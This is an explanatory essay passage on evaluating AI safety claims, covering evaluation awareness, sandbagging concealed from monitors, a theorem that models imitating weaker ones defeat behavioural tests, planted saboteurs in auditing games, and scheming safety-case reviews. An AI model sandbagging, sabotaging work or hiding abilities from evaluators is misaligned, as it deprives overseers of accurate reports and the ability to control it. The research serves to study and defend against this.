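These figures are from May 2025, and the models tested were far weaker than current ones. Models below a certain size showed almost no faking, and increasing the size from 32 billion to 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) raised the rate by over 30 percent in some cases. If that trend has continued, the largest current models recognise tests considerably more often. That would fit the finding in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that models now distinguish evaluation from deployment. The method also misses any model that recognises a test without writing that down.

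In tests of ability, a model that recognises the test can mislead evaluators by sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Mahran recounts a 2025 experiment in which Li and colleagues told models to underperform while a second model monitored their reasoning and answers. Of the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor missed 2 to 6 percent when the models did not know about it and 16 to 36 percent when they did. Most models were also less successful at underperforming when they tried to hide it. These models could therefore conceal sandbagging, but not reliably. Because they were told to sandbag, the experiment is not evidence that they would do so unprompted.

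### A judge who reads only the final answer

Li and colleagues measured how well some models hid an ability from one monitor. Mahran gives a mathematical argument about what any evaluator could learn from a model's behaviour, starting from the principle that an evaluator's verdict cannot depend on a difference the evaluator cannot perceive.

In Mahran's example, a worked solution consists of reasoning, which is either valid or flawed, and a final answer from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions. A judge reads only the final answer. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the judge sends a solution to a model, and the model passes if it sends back a solution with the same final answer.

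Suppose the judge tests two solutions that are identical except that one ends in 3 and the other in 8. A model that misreads every 8 as a 3 must give both the same reply and get at least one wrong, so it cannot hide the weakness. But a model that reads final answers correctly and ignores the reasoning can pass all 20 cases, with exactly the same replies as a model that also reads the reasoning. The judge then cannot tell which of the two it is testing.

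A second judge could check whether the reasoning is valid. The model that reads the reasoning can pass this harder test, and passing would prove that it has this ability. But if it keeps replying as though it could not read the reasoning, it fails on every flawed solution, just like the model that really cannot. Judges who check more can prove that a model has more abilities, but they still cannot tell whether a model that fails is unable or unwilling.

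To state this generally, write s ≡_A s′ when the evaluator A cannot tell the prompts s and s′ apart, and s ≡_B s′ when the model B cannot. The model is at least as sharp as the evaluator if, for every pair of prompts,

s ≡_B s′ implies s ≡_A s′

Passing the echo test on every prompt proves that this condition holds, which sets a minimum on the distinctions the model draws. Failing proves that the model confuses some pair that the evaluator separates, but only if the model was trying to pass. Behaviour therefore gives a one-sided bound, because it can show that a model draws a distinction but cannot show that the model lacks one unless the model cooperates.

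Mahran adds that if a model exactly reproduces the behaviour of a weaker one, no evaluator who sees only behaviour can tell them apart. This is true almost by definition. It also means that a detector that treats failures on the echo test as a sign of concealment would wrongly flag models that really are weak, and would miss a model that imitates a weaker one perfectly.

### How far the bound reaches

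The proofs assume that the model's reply depends only on the current prompt, not on earlier ones, and that the model distinguishes two prompts either completely or not at all. They also require the evaluator to try every relevant prompt, which is impossible in practice. Randomness weakens the minimum somewhat, because a model that confuses two prompts could pass on both by luck. The probability of this is at most one in four, or at most 4^(−m) if the evaluator tries each prompt m times.

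A more serious limitation is that language models can copy text. A model that can repeat its prompt word for word can tell all prompts apart, so it passes the echo test whether or not it understands them. Mahran acknowledges this and claims only that the results are about telling things apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for doing a task. The echo test is therefore a poor measure of real language models' abilities.

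The negative half of the result holds up better because it requires only that exact imitation be possible. Mahran concludes that any safety case that relies only on a model's behaviour to show that it lacks an ability must assume that the model cooperated. This seems right as a statement about proof, but developers rarely claim proof, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely a real model is to imitate a weaker one exactly. The model would have to be willing, know how the weaker model behaves, and be able to reproduce that behaviour on every prompt the evaluators try. In the earlier formula, Mahran shows that w is above zero and that further behavioural tests cannot remove the part of it due to exact imitation. If that part is one in a thousand, a failed search can still be strong evidence that the model lacks the ability.

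The theorem also does not cover tests that change the model, such as further training or adding random noise to its internal parameters. Ordinary models get steadily worse with more noise, but Mahran, Tice and colleagues (2025) found that models told to underperform often got better, presumably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it disrupted the ability. The improvement was significant in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark in which the researchers had instructed the model to underperform. There was less evidence for cases where the model only came across a reason to do badly, which the researchers tested with one model and a few dozen mathematics problems.

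Evidence also helps if the model cannot influence it, as with a computer log it has no access to. Mahran notes that asking the model to explain itself does not provide such evidence, because the model writes the explanation too. Evaluators have limits of their own, which raises the question of who certifies them, who certifies those certifiers, and so on.

### Google DeepMind's inability argument

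In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument does not assume that the model is well-intentioned. Six reviewers with the Arcadia Impact taskforce each spent about one day a week for three months examining the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes their review.

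By the reviewers' account, the argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can put to use.
- The model lacks one or the other.

If both premises are true, the model cannot cause severe harm. The evidence for the second premise is that the model did badly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The tests are proxy tasks, so the safety case's claim that the model lacks these abilities in general is an inference from its failures on them.

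Many of the reviewers' criticisms concern the inference, and would hold even if every test result were accurate. For example, the first premise may be false. Google DeepMind supported it partly by claiming that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers reply by citing two accidents that caused severe harm without anyone hiding anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes.

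The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample to the claim as worded. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe financial harm. Neither case involved someone trying to cause harm without getting caught, so these accidents count less against the narrower claim about scheming. But the safety case's headline claim is that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned". It does not mention scheming, and the reviewers are right that the argument does not support a claim that broad.

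The reviewers also argue that a deployed model may need less ability than the tests look for. The software around it might supply situational awareness by putting internal documents in its prompt or keeping a memory between sessions. The tests mostly examined the model by itself in single sessions.

The reviewers' most important objection to the inference is that the model could have sandbagged. Google DeepMind listed sandbagging as a limitation but did not explain why readers could rule it out. A model with some situational awareness might realise that it was being tested for situational awareness and fail on purpose. The safety case therefore assumes that the model lacks this ability, which is what it is trying to show. The reviewers offer no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro sandbagged, but the burden of proof is on the developer, and the failed tests are consistent with both a model that lacks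 the ability and one that hides it.

The reviewers also criticize the data. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness check whether the model notices that it has to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers count the eleven as about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they find two informative, one on covering tracks and one on evading a monitor. In another, the models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 percent of the time, which is not evidence of inability. The tests also had few human participants for comparison, and Google DeepMind itself called some of its thresholds somewhat arbitrary. More varied tests and more participants would fix most of these problems, but would not answer the objection about sandbagging.

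Barrett and colleagues rate the evidence as moderate support for the claim that the model lacks robust stealth on these tasks, but weak support for the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They give the same two ratings for situational awareness. They used words instead of numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

The reviewers held the safety case to the standard needed to justify deploying a highly dangerous system, though they could not establish whether Google had used it to make such a decision. They point out that safety-critical industries often require failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can demonstrate by testing a system from the outside. By that standard, no argument from failed tests would be adequate, however well the developer ran the tests. The case looks better as research.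 Google DeepMind had itself listed many of the doubts, and the reviewers could criticise the argument in such detail only because the company had set it out clearly.

### Zero Energy

Even a justified claim that a model can't do something may not stay useful for long. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models breaking into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished.

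The network had stronger security than The Last Ones, and the institute had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

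Some conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says that all three models had their cyber safeguards disabled. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result therefore does not show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a well-defended company.

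Favourable conditions, by contrast, make a failure stronger evidence of inability. GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards were off, so they cannot explain its failures. But those failures show only that the model did not succeed with the methods and budget that the institute gave it. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are more conclusive. They show, with 95 percent confidence, that its success rate under these conditions is at least 78 percent, and that would hold even if the model had hidden abilities or would do better with different prompts.

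An inability claim can stop being useful in two ways. People may find better tools and prompts for the same model, which makes a claim about what it can do in practice false. More often, a developer replaces the model. The success of GPT-6 Astra did not make the claim about GPT-5.6 Sol false, but the claim no longer gave reassurance about what OpenAI's models could do. Under its policy for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, the models it developed before the next regular test would not reach the dangerous level. Barrett and colleagues object that Google was meanwhile working to improve planning and awareness of context to make a better product.

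OpenAI no longer makes the inability claim about its strongest models' cyber abilities. In its framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that level, and it later rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical at launch. Saying "cannot rule out" is a sensible way to handle an inconclusive search, because the company then prepares for the ability until it has good evidence that the ability is absent.

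### The defence of inability claims

Inability claims are easiest to defend when the danger comes from people misusing the model, as Barnett and Thiergart argued. The experiments with password-locked models support this, since a few good examples often recovered the hidden ability. If skilled evaluators with further training, good tools and a large budget cannot get a model to do something, an attacker with fewer resources probably can't either. This argument is weaker if the attacker is a wealthy state, and it fails if attackers can obtain the model itself and keep working on it for years.

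For harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, there is no attacker to compare with, but the developer can leave a safety margin by setting its threshold well below the dangerous level. A moderate elicitation gap, or a moderate improvement in the next model, then does not make the claim false.

The margin a developer needs depends on how fast models improve. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the AI Security Institute's estimates of how fast models' cyber "time horizon" is growing. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. If a developer's model can handle tasks a quarter as long as those the developer considers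 dangerous, two doublings would use up the margin. That would take 16 months on the first estimate and a little over nine on the second. Newer models have since exceeded the institute's projections.

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can rely on such margins at all. Developers often test for precursors, simpler abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. These tests give a warning only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor and appears long enough after it for a test to be run in between. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to predict how long that gap will be, or even to be sure that it exists.

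The third defence is that a model may be too weak to conceal anything. To sandbag, a model must recognise tests and fail them convincingly, and the smallest models that Fan and colleagues studied showed almost no sign of recognising tests. Anthropic relies on a related claim that its models have limited covert capabilities. But a developer would test for these abilities too, and a model that had them could hide them.

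One way to avoid this circularity is to start with a model so weak that nobody suspects it of hiding anything, and then test every successor. If abilities grow in small steps, the first model able to conceal something will probably do it clumsily, and evaluators will have a chance to notice. This seems to be the best answer to Mahran's theorem, because it gives a reason to think that exact imitation is unlikely. But it depends on the steps being small, and the step from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded, to GPT-6 Astra, which always did, looks very large.

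Some of that jump may come from the scoring. An attack on a network counts as a success only if every stage works. If an attack has 32 stages and a model has a 90 percent chance of getting through each one, it completes about 3 percent of attacks. At 99 percent, it completes about 73 percent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two models on challenges graded by difficulty. Success rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". On this test, GPT-5.6 Sol already had a good part of the ability that its Zero Energy results suggested it lacked. Evaluators can therefore get earlier warning by recording how far a model gets, as the AI Security Institute did with The Last Ones. Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of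 the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never reached the end.

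## How doubts add up across a whole argument

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how confident to be in the main claim of its safety case. That confidence depends on how the doubts about all the smaller claims combine. Barrett and colleagues calculated this for their argument about taking a model offline within seven days after a new kind of cyberattack. The argument has sub-claims about detection, revision and shutdown, each of which depends on a piece of evidence and a side-claim. A further side-claim, that there are no delays between these steps, makes seven components. The conclusion is secure only if all seven hold.

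Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules for such cases. If a claim C follows from the components S₁ to Sₙ taken together, and the components are independent, the product rule gives

P(C) = P(S₁) × P(S₂) × … × P(Sₙ)

The sum-of-doubts rule gives a minimum, where the doubt about a component is 1 minus its probability:

P(C) ≥ 1 − [doubt(S₁) + doubt(S₂) + … + doubt(Sₙ)]

This minimum holds however the components are related, because the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. If that sum is more than 1, the minimum is zero.

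The example uses invented probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 percent for the evidence; 80, 90 and 70 percent for the matching side-claims; and 80 percent for the claim that there are no delays. The product rule gives the conclusion a probability of about 17 percent. The doubts add up to 150 percent, so the other rule guarantees no minimum probability above zero.

Barrett and colleagues then calculated how probable each component must be to give 95 percent confidence in the conclusion. If all seven components are equally probable, each needs a probability of about 99.3 percent under either rule. The two rules give nearly the same answer at this level because two unlikely failures rarely happen together. Barrett and colleagues think developers would find it extremely difficult to reach 99.3 percent, especially for forecasts such as whether executives would withdraw a product. A full safety case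 is also much larger than this fragment. With seventy independent components at 99.3 percent each, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 61 percent.

Even 95 percent may be too low when the stakes are high. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk R, given the probability P_ok that the argument is correct:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok

Suppose a developer argues that the yearly probability of a disaster is one in ten million, and is 95 percent confident that the argument is correct. Suppose also that the probability would be one in 10,000 if the argument were wrong. The overall probability is then about one in 200,000, roughly fifty times what the developer claimed. Nearly all of it comes from the 5 percent chance that the argument is wrong, so lowering the one-in-ten-million figure would hardly help.

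### More honest arguments get lower scores

Under both rules, adding any uncertain claim lowers the result. If Barrett and colleagues had left out the four side-claims, the product rule would have given 43 percent instead of 17, even though the developer's emergency procedures would have been the same. Omitting a claim has the same effect on the result as being certain of it, so a developer can raise its computed confidence by stating fewer of the claims its argument depends on.

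The 43 percent is the probability that the conclusion is true, assuming all the side-claims are true. A reviewer needs to check the assumptions behind two safety cases before comparing their overall probabilities.

Some of the drop in confidence comes from careless estimation. Splitting a claim into two parts should not change its probability, so a claim at 90 percent might become two independent parts at about 95 percent each. An author who gives each part 90 percent out of habit ends up with 81 percent. But when writing out a step reveals a doubt nobody had considered, the lower figure is more accurate.

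Bloomfield and Rushby suggested letting assessors raise the result by hand, to credit authors who take smaller, better-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to compare. It seems better to reflect this credit in the probabilities of the individual claims, where a reviewer can question it.

### Choosing a formula

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They object that both produce very low confidence in the top claim of a large argument and barely account for how the argument works. In their newer method, the formula depends on why a claim has several sub-claims. The table applies their formulas to three sub-claims with probabilities of 90, 85 and 80 percent.

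| How the sub-claims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, relationship unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All are needed, independent | Product | 61% |
| All are needed, each builds on the last | Product, using 89% and 95% for the second and third once the earlier ones hold | 76% |
| Each covers a separate situation | Average, weighted 50, 30 and 20% | 86.5% |
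| All support the same claim, with complete overlap | Highest of the three | 90% |
| All support the same claim, with independent doubts | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The results range from 55 to 99.7 percent, so a mistake about how the claims are related can matter far more than an error of a few percentage points in their probabilities. Bloomfield and Rushby put the seven-day argument in the third row. Its sub-claims are already conditional on the earlier stages, so multiplying their probabilities is exactly right.

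A weighted average of the probabilities of the parts suits a claim that the system will cope with whichever situation arises next. It is too high for a claim whose parts must all be true, such as the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk from conventional or novel attacks. If the two parts of that claim are independent and each has a 90 percent probability, the whole claim has an 81 percent probability, but the weighted average is 90 percent.

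### When a second line of evidence helps

The last row of the table shows why developers look for several kinds of evidence for the same claim. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing makes them 95 percent confident, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, makes them 90 percent confident. If the doubts are independent, the remaining doubt is 5 percent of 10 percent, or 0.5 percent, and confidence rises to 99.5 percent.

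The argument also needs a side-claim that the doubts about the testing and the static analysis are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby give this side-claim 90 percent confidence and multiply the combined 99.5 percent by it, which reduces the total to 89.5 percent. They take this to show that diversity adds little when the side-claim is doubtful. But the total is below the 95 percent that testing provided alone, and adding the static analysis should not have made anyone less confident. If the side-claim is false, the engineers still have the testing. Giving 90 percent weight to the case where the doubts are independent, with 99.5 percent confidence, and 10 percent weight to the case where they are not, with 95 percent confidence, produces a total of about 99 percent.

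Multiplying doubts can also count the same prior confidence twice. Suppose the engineers were 90 percent confident before doing anything, and the static analysis was so weak that it left them at 90 percent. The rule would still cut their doubt tenfold. A formula that Barrett and colleagues take from Assurance 2.0 avoids this by asking what the second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to the first, E₁:

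P(C | E₂ ∧ E₁) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C ∧ E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which E₂ changes the probability of the claim. If E₂ is as likely given E₁ alone as it is given both E₁ and the claim, the factor is 1 and E₂ leaves that probability unchanged.

A shared assumption can remove most of the benefit of using several tests. In an example with invented figures, a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its model is disposed to sabotage its users' work. It runs one test that gives the model an opportunity to sabotage software and another that gives it an opportunity to falsify research data. A safe model passes both. A dangerous model also passes both if it recognises tests. Otherwise, it has an independent 10 percent chance of passing each.

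| Probability that the model is dangerous | If no dangerous model recognises tests | If one dangerous model in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 50% | 50% |
| After passing one test | 9.1% | 16.0% |
| After passing both | 1.0% | 9.8% |

In the right-hand column, a dangerous model has a 19 percent chance of passing the first test. More than half of that chance comes from models that recognise tests, which are certain to pass the second test too. A dangerous model that has passed once therefore has a 57 percent chance of passing again. With "the model is dangerous" as the claim C, the formula gives 0.57/0.93, or about 0.62, so the second pass reduces the probability of danger by only about two fifths. A developer who knew the 19 percent figure for each test but treated the tests as independent would put the probability of danger after two passes at 3.5 percent instead of 9.8. Further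 tests with the same weakness could never bring that probability below 9.1 percent.

Shared causes have the opposite effect on claims that must all be true. Barrett and colleagues note that one team and one budget might support detection, revision and shutdown. If two necessary claims each have a 90 percent probability and depend entirely on the same budget, the probability that both are true is 90 percent, but multiplying their probabilities gives 81 percent. A developer can avoid both errors by stating the shared assumption once and estimating every other probability on the condition that it holds.

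For more complicated relationships, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another, with software to do the calculations. In their example, engineers use the same specification to write a program and to judge its test results, so an error in the specification can affect both. With the figures Bloomfield and Rushby invented for the example, an incorrect program has a 33 percent chance of passing its tests. If the engineers first require good evidence that the specification is testable, the chance falls to 13 percent. The network shows where more work would help, but it can include only the dependencies that the people drawing it know about.

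### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such methods. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed them to see whether the results stayed plausible. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for this test.

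One counterexample concerned a system with 21 hazards. When Graydon and Holloway rated the evidence about one hazard as almost certainly inadequate, the score for overall safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, because good evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. The score fell to 0.08 when they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system. When they used a different method and reduced confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent, confidence that the system was safe fell from 90 percent to 86 percent.

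Graydon and Holloway also object that the inventors offered little evidence that their methods work in practice. One had run an experiment with 31 master's students, and another had surveyed 21 safety experts, but most had only shown that a worked example gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway conclude that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

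Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures come from calculating confidence in an argument before anyone has judged it sound. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first check the logic and resolve the defeaters, so they would reject an argument with a nearly worthless list of hazards before calculating anything. Even if they accepted it, multiplying by confidence in the list would reduce 90 percent to 0.09 percent, which is a sensible answer.

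This deals with the counterexamples fairly well, but the protection depends on the reviewers' judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak sub-claim among many, so they keep the older rules as a supplementary check. Their reply also does not provide the missing validation, because a method can pass every counterexample and still give inaccurate figures.

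Practitioners are mostly sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases. Thirteen had negative views of quantitative methods, one had a positive view and five had no clear opinion. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful probabilities. The opinions of 19 people are weak evidence about whether the methods are accurate, but they suggest that a computed figure would not persuade many of the people who have to approve a system.

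Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby think the figures mean little as absolute values and should be used for comparison, for instance to find where further work would add the most confidence. In slides for NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield writes that the purpose is to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict".

In the seven-day argument, Barrett and colleagues' figures imply that answering the doubt about whether monitoring catches attacks would raise confidence in the conclusion from 17 to 25 percent. Answering the doubt about whether staff would follow the shutdown procedure would raise it only to 20 percent. Under the product rule, this ranking depends only on how much each answer improves its own component, so errors in the estimates for other components don't affect it. Comparing two different arguments is riskier, because the one with fewer stated assumptions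 has an advantage.

### Asking a panel of language models

All these calculations need starting probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried to obtain them with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to panellists whose answers changed little between rounds, so a panellist that ignored good objections would also get more weight.

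To validate the panel, Barrett and colleagues gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. People had posted the questions after the model's training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the experiment. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters: its stated probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Its members also tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, although this result fell just short of statistical significance.

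A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 percent of the events happened, a forecaster who said "40 percent" every time would be perfectly calibrated. The panel did give less extreme probabilities than the humans. The validation questions also had definite answers, whereas a doubt such as "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" may never be settled.

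Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber template. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62 and 73 percent, and gave 19 percent to the possibility that models scheme and get around further training. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times and count the similar results in its favour. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 50 independent experts. Adding human experts, as Barrett and colleagues suggest, would help, and a newer model might forecast better than GPT-4o-mini. The estimates would still have to become much more precise, because they typically varied by four to seven percentage points between runs, and the seven-day argument needs components at 99.3 percent.

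## Testing whether the evidence supports the claim

A developer that doubts whether a test supports its safety claim can ask experts how likely the doubt is to be correct, or run an experiment to find out. A short calculation shows why the experiment is often more useful than testing the model further.

Let s be the probability that a test is valid, which here means that it can detect the fault the claim is about. Assume that an invalid test comes out clean whatever the model is like, and that a safe model always passes a valid test. If Λ is the likelihood ratio of a clean result on a valid test, then after allowing for doubt about the test,

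likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − s) + sΛ

Suppose a valid test would miss one unsafe model in a hundred, so Λ is 0.01, and the developer is 90 percent sure its test is valid. The developer could run twice as many tests of the same kind, which squares Λ, or gather enough evidence to be 99 percent sure the test is valid.

| | s | Λ | Likelihood ratio | Reduction in the odds that the model is unsafe |
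|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 9-fold |
| Twice as many tests | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.100 | 10-fold |
| Better evidence of validity | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 50-fold |

Doubling the testing barely changes the original figure of 0.109, because 0.1 of it comes from the chance that the test is invalid. The formula for repeated searches had the same form, with w in place of 1 − s.

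An invalid test can make models look safe or unsafe. A broken scorer, for example, might label every answer harmful. Developers tend to investigate a test that every model fails, but they have little reason to investigate one that every model passes.

The AI Security Institute acknowledges a doubt of this kind in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Its evaluators had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. They warn that they might miss a model disposed to sabotage, because it might act only when confident of escaping notice. To check one part of the test's validity, they asked models to tell real coding sessions from simulated ones, and the models did little better than chance. This result is a reason to raise s somewhat, although the simulated sessions in this check involved ordinary tasks, and a model might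 find an opportunity for sabotage more suspicious.

### Auditing games

Researchers can also check a test by running it on a model in which they have planted a fault, which is called a positive control. Suppose the developer in the table does this, and a valid test would catch the planted fault 99 percent of the time. If the test misses the fault, the probability that the test is valid falls from 90 percent to about 8 percent. If the test catches it, the test can evidently detect that fault in that model, but a fault in the new model may be harder to detect.

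In an auditing game, one team trains several models, some of them faulty, and another team examines them without knowing which are which. In an early version from 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a single model to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to hide this. Three of the four teams that examined the model discovered its hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Since all four teams examined the same model, the result does not show how often their methods would work on other models.

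Anthropic cites its pre-release audit as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company, and it has used a game to test that audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to study the results and correctly judged whether each of the five models was a saboteur.

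This was a good control in that it tested the procedure, and even the person, that Anthropic relies on. But three detections out of three show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the audit catches at least 37 percent of such saboteurs. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they did.

The agent's report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were lost when it combined thousands of conversations into averages and a summary. Bowman found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The claim that the audit would reveal an open saboteur was therefore true only when a human took part, rather than relying on the automated summary alone. Anthropic could hardly have established this without planting the saboteurs.

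Auditors do worse when somebody is trying to fool them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with two models that underperformed on purpose and three that did not. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and flagging all three harmless ones, whose odd habits looked suspicious. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

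The false alarms matter as much as the miss, because an auditor who flags nearly everything provides as little information as a red team that succeeds against both safe and unsafe models.

Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an evaluator could use it to measure what a model can do, but not to tell whether the model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate.

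Sheshadri and colleagues ran more audits by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 faults, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and one correct guess was enough to count as a success. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of investigations when it could only chat with the model and in 58.0 percent with the best additional tool. An earlier agent did better on a smaller set, finding 7 of 10 planted behaviours, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by researchers at Anthropic.

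Detection also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of investigations of the easiest type of model and 22.2 percent of the hardest. Tools that helped the agent with the easy models often made no difference or distracted it when it investigated the hard ones. A developer that tested its audit only on the easiest type would measure a detection rate more than twice as high as on the hardest.

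Even at the best of these rates, a clean audit would be fairly weak evidence that a model has no faults. If an auditor finds 58 percent of faults and never raises a false alarm, a clean result is 0.42 times as likely for a faulty model as for a fault-free one. At 22.2 percent, the ratio is 0.78. AuditBench contains no fault-free models, so it can't be used to measure how often the agent would raise false alarms. Any false alarms would bring both ratios closer to 1, making a clean result even weaker evidence.

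Checking research is also difficult. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that human auditors could not reliably tell honest experiments from ones a human expert had sabotaged. The auditors fully identified the planted flaws only 17 percent of the time.

### Planted faults and natural ones

A common objection to auditing games is that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a fault by giving a finished model some extra training on a narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a study of 33 such models, found that this training leaves marks in a model's internal activity that an investigator can use to work out the subject. A fault that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave no such marks.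 Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models may be unrealistically easy to audit for this reason. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that some techniques got their saboteurs to reveal themselves only because of how the team had trained them.

Planted faults may also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that came to underperform through its own reasoning might leave a written plan that an auditor could read.

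The objection that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones weakens good audit results more than bad ones. If planted faults are easier to find, an audit that misses most of them will probably miss most natural ones too, so a bad result is still informative. But when an audit catches every planted fault, the developer still has to argue that natural faults would be as easy to find.

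Researchers can strengthen this argument by removing the most obvious clues. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes training a classifier to distinguish the altered model's written reasoning from the original's. If the classifier is right only 50 percent of the time, it cannot detect any change in style from the planted fault. The method assumes that a naturally faulty model would resemble a normal one apart from its fault, which is plausible but hard to check without an example. Using several kinds of planted fault also helps, because an audit that catches all of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one training method.

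### 153 novices in a laboratory

Developers who use a proxy task can sometimes also measure the outcome it stands for. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Many people worried that such a model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus, but answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping somebody do it.

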